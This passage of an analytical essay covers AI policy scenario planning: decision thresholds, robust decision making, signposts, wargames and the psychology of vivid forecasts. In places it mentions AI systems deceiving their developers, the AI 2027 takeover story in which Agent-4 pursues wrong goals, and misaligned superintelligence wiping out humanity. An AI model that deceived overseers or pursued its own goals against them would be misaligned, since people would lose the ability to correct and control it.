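These thresholds depend on the equal split between beneficial and mixed futures. If every future without a catastrophe were beneficial, rapid release would be best up to about 18%, and if they were all mixed, it would never be best. The threshold for a halt moves much less, between 56% and 67%. The thresholds also depend on the scores. If a catastrophe under rapid release subtracted 1,000 points instead of 100, the 7% threshold would fall to about 0.5%.

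The minister who used maximin never mentioned a probability, but made the same choice as somebody who thinks catastrophe is more than 62% likely. The minister who minimised regret acted like somebody whose estimate lies between 7% and 62%. Planners who leave out probabilities therefore still judge how likely catastrophe is, but they do so through their choice of rule and payoffs, where other people are less likely to notice the judgement and argue with it.

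### The argument over probabilities

CFG and GO-Science both declined to give likelihoods, which is defensible. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes "deep uncertainty" as when the people involved don't know, or don't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. AI fits that description well. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) notes that the OECD has scenarios ranging from a plateau to accelerated progress and couldn't rule out any of them.

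The forecasts are also fragile. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one given in a survey the year before. Rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Even people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, reach very different conclusions.

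Sarma and colleagues want planners to stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. They say defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

But planners also need to rank precautions, which is hard to do without probabilities. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures, each of which would prevent a loss of 100 points. The first guards against an event with a 2% chance and the second against an event with a 0.1% chance, so they are worth 2 points and 0.1 points on average. "Plausible" is itself a rough statement of probability, but if the government uses it for both events, it has no reason to prefer the first measure, which is worth 20 times as much. Defence planners face this choice too, since they can't prepare for every possible war.

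Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) argued in *Forecasting AI Progress* that reducing uncertainty about when AI advances will arrive would help governments make better decisions and researchers choose what to work on. They asked experts what the field should study, and one of the highest-ranked topics was how to make forecasts useful for action. Only 12 people completed the ratings, but the problem is real. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government can't tell from a forecast of a 20% chance whether its own policy would change that chance.

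The worked example has the same gap because it assumes that *p* is the same under every policy. A government might instead count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points under either release policy, but put its probability at 10% under rapid release and 4% under staged release. Staged release would then score higher, by 29.6 points to 26. Separate estimates for each policy, such as Lifland's for the different plans in *AI 2040*, are harder to make than a single forecast but much more useful.

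Many disagreements about probability also don't affect the choice of policy. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and another who puts it at 50% would both choose staged release in the original example. Two experts who say 5% and 10% would choose different policies, even though their estimates are closer. A government can therefore work out its thresholds first and then ask only which side of them the probability falls on. This works well unless the probability is near a threshold, where even a small error can change the decision.

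### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a more systematic way of choosing under deep uncertainty. Lempert and Popper, two analysts at RAND, began developing it in the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Both problems were too unpredictable for an ordinary forecast, so they looked for actions that would work reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a very wide range of futures.

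*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that starts with a proposed policy and uses computers to stress-test it over many possible futures. Analysts may run a model thousands or even millions of times with different assumptions, then look for what the failures have in common. This gives them a small number of scenarios that matter for the decision. In one case Lempert describes, analysts used the method to find weaknesses in a transport plan for the Sacramento region of California. CFG and GO-Science worked in the opposite order and wrote their scenarios before anyone had chosen a policy to test.

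The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using exploratory modeling for AI. As a simple invented example, suppose a law requires a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, the threshold CFG used, and training a dangerous model currently takes 10²⁸, ten times as many. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, the number of operations needed to train the dangerous model falls to the threshold after log 10 / log *g* years. At CFG's estimate of a threefold improvement a year, that takes about two years.

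An analyst who wanted the law to last five years would test it against thousands of values of *g* and other assumptions, such as how much secret training the inspectors miss. Even with perfect inspectors, the law fails within five years if efficiency improves by more than about 58% a year, because 1.58⁵ ≈ 10. The analyst could then add a clause that lowers the threshold each year in line with measured progress, and test the law again. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends this kind of responsive rule. But if efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would be 243 times lower after five years, and the law would cover many small developers.

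Robust decision making can reintroduce probabilities unnoticed. If the analyst draws *g* evenly from 1.1 to 5, the original law fails in about 88% of runs. If the range is 1.1 to 2, it fails in about 46%. Neither figure is the chance that the law will fail, because both depend on a range the analyst picked. The 58% limit is more useful because it doesn't depend on the range and officials can compare it with actual progress.

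*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers a broader AI example. It recommends that the United States government avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many options open as it can, rather than try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. A country that followed this advice might give up some of the rewards of coming first, much as staged release gives up 15 points in the beneficial future.

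### Low-regret measures and signposts

Some measures, such as independent testing of AI systems, are worth taking before anybody knows which future is coming. If progress is slow, testing can stop a government from spending heavily on a technology that doesn't deliver, and if progress is fast, testing gives an early warning. Sarma and colleagues want testing to be continuous and done outside the leading AI companies, because the best-known tests often stop being informative within two years.

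"Low-regret" is a more accurate name for such measures than "no-regrets", CIGI's term, because testing costs money in every future. Suppose a measure loses 1 point in every future but prevents a 20-point loss in the catastrophic one. It is worth taking if the catastrophic future has more than a 5% chance. A government needn't worry much about one such measure, but if it adopts 20 without considering probabilities, their combined losses will cancel the whole gain from rapid release in the mixed future.

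For more expensive measures, a government can choose a signpost, an observable event that triggers a change of plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI. They say planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research.

The software signpost, a two-week project of 80 working hours, may already be close. In February 2026, METR measured a task length of 12 hours at a success rate of about 50%. Reaching 80 hours would take between two and three doublings. If task length doubles every three months, AI would reach the signpost around October 2026, and if it doubles every seven months, around September 2027.

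A signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a country needs 18 months to train inspectors for AI companies, and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every three months. Task length would grow 64-fold during the training. To have inspectors ready when AI can do projects that take two working weeks, the government would have to start training them when AI can do 75-minute tasks. Signposts for slow measures therefore have to come long before the danger, and they will produce more false alarms.

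The research signpost has a different problem. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research AI does, but Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not want to publish the figure if its competitors don't. A government relying on this signpost would need a legal right to see the evidence.

Sarma and colleagues would use new AI capabilities to guide safety measures, and changes in the labour market to guide help for workers. This is sensible for safety, where waiting for harm could mean waiting for a catastrophe. It works less well for jobs, because the American figures can't yet show how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI.

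### Losses that nobody can undo

Payoffs work best for losses a country can recover from. In the worked example, a catastrophe under rapid release scores −100 points and the beneficial future scores 60. On these scores, a gamble with a 37.5% chance of catastrophe and a 62.5% chance of the beneficial future is worth the same as no change (0.375 × 100 = 0.625 × 60). The gamble might be tolerable if "catastrophe" means a severe recession, but hardly anyone would accept it if it means human extinction.

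Increasing the penalty for extinction helps only up to a point. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any policy with some chance of causing it has an expected value of minus infinity. A halt that leaves a one-in-a-million risk then absurdly scores the same as rapid release with a one-in-ten risk. A more workable approach is to set a limit on the chance of extinction and compare benefits only among the policies that stay below it. But planners still have to estimate that chance, and they have no good rule if every policy exceeds the limit.

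A single table of payoffs also leaves out what a government can learn by waiting. Suppose a one-year halt lowers the score by 5 points in every future, but the government learns which future is coming and can then choose the best policy for it. The temporary halt then scores −15, 20 and 55 in the three futures. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, its expected value is 32.25, compared with 28.5 for staged release, 26 for rapid release and 1.25 for a permanent halt. The temporary halt scores highest because the government can still choose any policy afterward, whereas it can't undo the rapid release of open-weight models.

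The calculation assumes that people would learn something during the year. If they didn't, the government would have lost 5 points and would face the same choice again, perhaps with a rival now in the lead. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore say what people would find out during it and how. *AI 2040* tries to do this by describing the research that the pause is for. Such detail is one benefit of scenario scrutiny.

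### Whose payoffs?

The scores in the table are for the whole country, but people within it can disagree about what counts as a good result. Suppose the 60 points for rapid release in the beneficial future are an average of 130 for the half of the population who own shares in AI companies and −10 for the half who lose work. Staged release gives the two halves 50 and 40. Even with a better forecast, someone who cares about the total would prefer rapid release in that future, while someone who cares most about the worse-off would prefer staged release.

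Sarma and colleagues argue that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecasts and still reach different conclusions, because they weigh security and innovation differently.

Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, proposes handling values much as analysts handle facts in robust decision making. Analysts start with a wide range of ethical and factual views, find which combinations change the ranking of the policies, and look for actions that do well under most of the views. Here, staged release would be a reasonable compromise, since people who care about the total would lose only 15 points and the worse-off half would get 50 points more than under rapid release.

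The approach is less helpful when no compromise exists. Someone who thinks no government has the right to gamble with human survival can't compromise with someone who thinks it is wrong to delay cures for people who are dying now. Analysis can show them where they disagree, but the choice between their positions is political.

### Playing out the decision

Tables also rest on the assumption that a government will carry out the policy it chose, which role-play exercises can test. Avin identified these exercises as one of the more promising ways to explore AI futures, provided they are realistic and draw on data, and he and his colleagues later developed a game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

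In the standard version of the game, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose their moves without knowing what the others are doing, and a facilitator then works out what happens. Teams can take only two policy actions a turn, so they have to neglect something. They also decide which AI research to fund. A team that deploys AI powerful enough to transform society rolls dice to see whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach this stage together, and a single unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If three teams each deploy a system with an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three systems are safe is only about 51%.

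No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew about AI safety. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one well-resourced team cheated. In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader.

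Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation while the companies were automating jobs on a large scale. Global stability started at 7 out of 10 and typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Players had the best chance of a good ending when governments took control of their AI companies and reached international agreements, though deception sometimes wrecked those agreements.

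These results come from the recollections of three facilitators who also helped to design the game, so they don't measure how real leaders would behave. The average session lasted less than five hours. Players risk nothing by deploying a dangerous system, and a team that delays may miss the most exciting part of the game. Secretly inviting players to break a treaty also makes them more likely to think of cheating. Still, the games give a reason to doubt that people who know about a danger will stop when their rivals don't.

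That doubt affects the worked example, because staged release requires somebody to hold back at each stage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies and officials give in to pressure and turn staged release into rapid release. The expected loss in the catastrophic future then rises from 30 points to 65, and the maximum regret rises to 55, the same as for a halt. If the chance is above 50%, a halt has the smaller maximum regret, provided the government could maintain it. The same pressures would make a halt hard to maintain too, so a government should spend some of its effort on making its chosen policy difficult to abandon.

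Shorter exercises can test one crisis at a time. Rich Girven describes a RAND series called "Day After AGI", in which teams had run nine crisis scenarios 52 times in total. Each run lasts two hours and involves about 13 people. The series is meant to identify the abilities and plans a government would need. After a scenario in which AI makes biological weapons easier to develop, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, proposed better disease surveillance, monitoring the spread of dangerous AI, and stronger intelligence work. Disease surveillance would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon, so it is close to a low-regret measure.

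### Choosing scenarios for diversity

Every method so far depends on which futures planners include. *Polyscene*, published in October 2026, offers a way to choose them by computer. An analyst describes the actors, their goals, the actions they can take and the conditions each action requires. The analyst also picks the drivers that distinguish one future from another and a "budget", the maximum number of events in a story. The program then finds every combination of driver values that a sensible chain of events can reach within the budget, and returns one story for each.

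Choosing stories for diversity rather than likelihood gives familiar futures no advantage. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor instead favoured the chains of events that experts considered more probable, then grouped similar ones into scenarios. That approach suits planners who need to explain the present or decide what to prepare for first. Diversity is better for stress-testing, where planners want to find unfamiliar futures in which a policy fails.

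As a demonstration, *Polyscene* applies the program to six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events. The program produced eight stories, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those five pairs actually fought in the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs did. A random choice of five pairs would have included all three wars about 2% of the time.

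This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the model after the wars had started, and the paper doesn't present the comparison as an independent test. Iran was also already hostile to Israel and the United States in the starting data, so many analysts would have listed those pairs. With a budget of five events, the program couldn't include both the war in Ukraine and the American war with Iran, which overlapped in June 2025. It found that combination only with a budget of seven.

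Nobody has yet published a version for AI. Such a version would need a list of actions, such as stealing a model, signing a treaty or releasing a system's weights, and anything missing from the list couldn't appear in a story. In a case study of shipping, the program couldn't predict that a company would move goods across Panama by rail during a drought, because the researchers hadn't included railways.

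The program also drops any story in which nothing the analyst cares about changes. If the analyst listed only damage from misuse, the program would omit the same future that CFG did, in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse. The program would keep that future if the analyst also listed the benefits to hospitals and small companies.

It also always leaves out the future in which the drivers end up as the organisation expects. The researchers did this on purpose, because scenarios should challenge their readers. But a government that tested its policies only against the remaining scenarios might choose a policy that does badly in the future it thinks most likely, so it would have to add that future separately.

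## Whether scenarios improve judgement or distort it

Planners read scenarios about unfamiliar futures to find flaws in their plans. But reading a vivid scenario may also lead people to think it more likely, even if it contains no new facts. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s.

### Imagining an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. Asking some students to explain the victory as well made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

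Imagining an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the last championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season match, but they didn't predict a better record.

Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining a disease that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely rather than more likely. If the same is true of AI, asking people to imagine a takeover might make it seem less likely, because most of them have no idea what one would look like. A detailed story such as *AI 2027* gives them a picture of one. Not all worry about AI comes from stories like this, though. The 32 members of the public who discussed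 the British scenarios were already more concerned than excited before they saw them.

None of this shows that imagination makes estimates worse. Carter won, so the students who imagined his victory were closer to the truth, though only by luck.

### A story that seems likelier than its ending

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen. An earthquake that causes a flood, for example, can't be more likely than a flood. People often judge otherwise, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman tested it in 1982 by asking some people how likely an outcome was, and others how likely the same outcome was together with a possible cause. The table shows the average probabilities (geometric means) they gave for events in 1983.

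| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| 115 people at a forecasting congress | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and the two suspend relations: 0.47% |
| The same 115 people | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

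Most of the people at the congress were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They still judged a break in relations to be over three times as likely when the scenario also included an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the break would be *if* Russia invaded. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate for the whole story. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, only 29% made the same mistake, so much of the error came from the link between the two facts. AI scenarios consist almost entirely of such links, and *AI 2027*, in which each event leads to the next, has more of them than most.

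The size of the error in AI scenarios is unknown, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke it. They also found ways to reduce it. When students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack and what percentage both had had one and were over 55, 65% gave the second figure as higher. That fell to 31% when they first had to estimate how many men were over 55, and to 11% when they also had to think of 100 actual men instead of percentages. A reader of *AI 2027* could likewise imagine 100 ways the next decade might go, then estimate in how many AI far exceeds human researchers, in how many of those it has the wrong goals, and in how many of *those* nobody stops it.

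Stories also make an outcome seem more probable if it follows from one chain of likely steps than if it could come about in many unlikely ways. Readers of a redemption scenario such as *AI 2040* may therefore overestimate the treaty's chances, because it could fail at many steps and no single failure looks likely.

The same habit can make people too relaxed about threats. Someone who finds the takeover in *AI 2027* far-fetched has rejected only one route to catastrophe. If there were ten independent routes with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

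### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts, one about the possible break-up of Canada and another about the Japanese economy, and reported the results in a 2005 book. Before the exercises, the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to roughly 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's *Mind Wide Open*, published on Bet On It.

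In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that the effect was larger for experts than for amateurs, and larger for stories about change than for stories in which things stay the same. It grew when the stories had more detail. It also affected "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and question their own, more than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but here their open-mindedness made their judgement worse, because they took every story seriously.

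Dividing every probability by 1.58, so that 40% becomes 25%, would still leave the probabilities of dramatic outcomes too high, because stories about change inflate probabilities more than stories about continuity do. This is a particular problem for AI, where most scenarios are about dramatic change.

It is less certain whether the exercises also made forecasts less accurate. Caplan reports that they did, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened. LeCompte mentions only "limited evidence" of this. Canada stayed together, so an exercise that made its break-up seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy, but the same exercise might have appeared to improve it if Quebec had left.

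A later forecasting project offers some evidence that scenarios can improve judgement. Participants received less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or developing scenarios. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the training a rare success in teaching people out of their biases. The scenario course covered drivers and best and worst cases, but it also taught forecasters to make their probabilities add up to 100%. The probabilities given by Tetlock's experts did not, so some of the damage may come from omitting this check rather than from the scenarios themselves.

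Scenarios can also help people remember their past predictions more accurately. After an event, forecasters tend to remember their predictions as better than they were. LeCompte reports that working through scenarios based on conditions at the time partly corrected these memories. A government could use such scenarios when it reviews an old AI policy, though it would be simpler to write down its predictions when it makes them.

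If people wrote down their expectations before reading a scenario, they could check afterwards how far the story had changed them. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Peter Scoblic warns that people who have imagined a future can start to see evidence of it everywhere, even while telling themselves that it isn't a prediction. O'Reilly's advice to watch for "news from the future" carries this risk unless readers also decide in advance what evidence would count against each future.

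### Does scenario planning lead to better decisions?

Most of these experiments measured people's probability estimates, but planners mainly use scenarios to improve their plans. A hospital team might greatly overestimate the chance of a cyberattack and still notice that it has no paper copies of its patients' prescriptions. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to judge how likely the outcome is.

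There is much less evidence about plans. Derbyshire (2022) argues in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that the field needs more experiments, because few of the 23 approaches that Bishop, Hines and Collins counted have been tested for effectiveness. A European Environment Agency report collected 52 pieces of research on scenario planning and still found too little about its influence to give much guidance. The report lists reasons why good scenarios fail to affect policy: they contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people who matter, have no proper place in the organisation, or ignore how its institutions work. But these reasons don't show that officials who use scenarios make better decisions.

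The field already has many reviews, but summarising the existing studies again can't replace experiments that nobody has run. *Scenario Planning in Organization* cites a review of reviews, on types of scenario planning and their effectiveness, that Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette published in *Futures* in 2023. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024) brings together the findings of systematic reviews on climate adaptation and tries to standardise the method. A standard method would help, because success with one method is weak evidence that another works.

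Some of the existing studies also don't measure judgement. One from 2006 looked at how scenario planning relates to whether people see their organisation as one that learns. Participants can leave a workshop convinced that they learned a great deal and then make the decision they would have made without it.

RAND had run its "Day After AGI" exercises 52 times. An institute with that many groups could run a better test by giving half of them a set of scenarios and the other half an ordinary briefing of the same length, then asking assessors who didn't know which groups had received which to look for flaws in the resulting plans. With 26 groups on each side, only a fairly large benefit would show up clearly, but governments would still learn more than they know now. Until then, the case for scenario planning rests mostly on the reasonable idea that people prepare better for things they have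 thought about.

### Doom, salvation and the people who foretell them

Critics from the humanities ask where AI stories get their shape and whom they serve. In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) use methods from biblical scholarship to examine posts, interviews, books and news articles. The prophets of the Hebrew Bible warned communities facing war and exile of what was coming and told them how to survive. According to the article, today's "AI prophets", also called "pastoral bros", similarly announce the end of the world as people know it and offer a new beginning. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that people had lost their optimism about the future and that the only way he knew to restore it was to create abundance through technology.

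Lagerkvist and colleagues think these speakers echo the Bible unintentionally. They argue that the pattern is so familiar that it gives the words force without anybody noticing and makes the speaker seem like the person to follow. The AI industry then builds some of its power on that authority.

*Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse* (Mascareño, 2024) describes a script in which catastrophe is coming but people can still avoid it if they act now. The script turns present choices into moral ones, justifies political action and attracts money. It also tends to oversimplify causes, crowd out other possible futures and replace explanation with ritual.

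Parts of *AI 2027* fit this description well. Two votes on a committee decide whether humanity goes extinct or spreads to other planets, and the team attributes the better ending partly to virtuous people winning power struggles. Britain's Slow Burn and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as normal technology hardly fit it. The complaint that other futures are crowded out is close to Avin's "half pipe of doom", and the remedy is the same: write more of the missing stories.

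Where a story comes from doesn't determine whether it is true. Mascareño applies the same analysis to climate change, and greenhouse gases warm the planet even if campaigners describe the danger in biblical terms. Finding out whether an AI system might deceive its developers requires studying AI systems.

The point about authority still holds despite this reply, and the psychology supports it. LeCompte notes that the public tends to judge forecasters by their fame, their institution and the detail in their scenarios, all of which may go with lower accuracy. So an expert with a detailed scenario is likely to convince people whether or not it is right. However, "AI prophets" is a broad category that covers company owners, scientists, scholars and journalists. A chief executive who is raising money and a researcher who wants the whole industry to stop may both talk about the end of the world,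 but they have different reasons for wanting to be believed.

Detail can also improve judgement by helping people catch mistakes. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work through specific possibilities even when each is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman similarly note that an inflation forecast of 6–9% can be more useful than one of 3–12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Because *AI 2027* gave dates and figures, its team could later work out that events were running slower than the scenario. A prediction that AI will "change everything" is too vague to be proved wrong. Even with a detailed scenario, though, readers can check only the early part while there is still time to change the outcome.

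### Present harms and rival stories

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that speculation about extinction gets in the way of regulating the harm AI does now. Their examples include the power of the largest technology companies, society's dependence on private infrastructure, and police use of AI against vulnerable groups. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers define dangerous AI by its consciousness, and one supposes that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality.

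The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of speculative arguments has been applied to AI. An argument begins with "if AI could do this", but later the "if" disappears and only the demand for action remains. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar error in which people judging how likely a whole story is are influenced by how likely its ending would be if the first part came true.

The criticism of the papers doesn't easily apply to the scenarios that governments and institutes now use. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, before *AI 2027* and most of the others came out. CFG gave each of its nine drivers a measurable definition, and none of them requires AI to be conscious. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is dangerous because it has the wrong goals and is good at research, whether or not it feels anything.

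The claim about diversion is harder to assess, since a review of papers on extinction can't show what legislators would otherwise have done. Bareis and colleagues note that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning of extinction in September 2023. Yet *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes the EU's AI Act as concentrating on present harms. Bareis and colleagues also cite a Californian bill about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", but the governor rejected it. These cases show that talk of extinction reached politicians. To show that it displaced anything, a researcher would have to compare how much time and money governments gave to present harms before and after such talk spread.

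Scenarios about advanced AI could divert attention from current problems, and this is most plausible where expertise is scarce. If a small ministry has three people who understand AI and all of them are planning for superintelligence, none of them is checking the software that decides who gets housing benefit. Measures such as independent testing and whistleblower protection avoid much of this conflict because they help with both current problems and future risks.

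Oldenburg and Papyshev treat existential risk as one of three rival stories, each of which narrows the choice of policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and calls for an international response to halt or strictly control development. The investor Marc Andreessen presents technology as the answer to every material problem, and so regulation as the enemy. The Distributed AI Research Institute puts marginalised communities first and defends their right to refuse harmful systems. Someone who accepts only one of these stories will hardly consider the remedies in the other two. Stress-testing a policy in several kinds of future partly protects a government against this.

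The study uses one text for each group, so it is a better guide to those texts than to everyone who shares the groups' concerns. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that all three stories treat AI's path as predetermined, which doesn't match their own account of those stories. DAIR thinks people can reshape or reject AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's call for an "off switch" implies that it believes people could still use one.

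### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

A scenario can change the future it describes. Sherman and colleagues mention a study in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Hopeful AI scenarios may work similarly, and this is part of what the Foresight Institute wants from its two pathways. Governments can also commit themselves to a future they have predicted. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research on AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Once a government has invested on that basis, it needs a return on the money and has to keep its promises, which helps make the prediction come true.

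Critics worry that threat scenarios do the same, and that a story about a race with China could help to start one. Suppose two governments each have to decide whether to race, with these invented payoffs:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 4 |

Both governments do best if both hold back, but one that holds back alone gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the other side races, holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 7(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is below 3/7, or about 43%. If each government puts *q* at 30%, both will hold back. If a convincing story in which the rival races then raises both estimates to 50%, both will race, and their belief in the story will have made it come true.

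The same story could also prevent the race. If it persuades both governments that whoever wins will lose control of the AI, racing becomes less attractive. If racing alone were now worth 3 instead of 7, and racing together 1 instead of 4, holding back would be better as long as *q* was below 87.5%, so both governments would hold back even if *q* were 50%.

*AI 2027* could push readers towards racing or away from it, since China steals an American model in the story but AI wins the race. In a footnote, its team says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling effect, but that it is not doing so and hopes the events never happen. This is a good answer about the team's motives, but the scenario's effect depends on whether readers remember the theft or the ending.

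Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks. JD Vance, the American vice president, said in an interview that he had read the paper. Asked whether the government could pause despite the arms race if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know. His answer doesn't show which way the scenario influenced him.

A warning that prevents a disaster will later look like a bad forecast. If governments had read *AI 2027* and agreed to slow AI development, its predictions would have been inaccurate, but it would have achieved what its team hoped. This also gives forecasters an excuse when a disaster they predicted never arrives, since they can say the warning worked. They can rule out this excuse by naming in advance the treaty or law that would prevent the disaster. If nobody adopts it and the disaster still doesn't come,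 the forecast was probably wrong.
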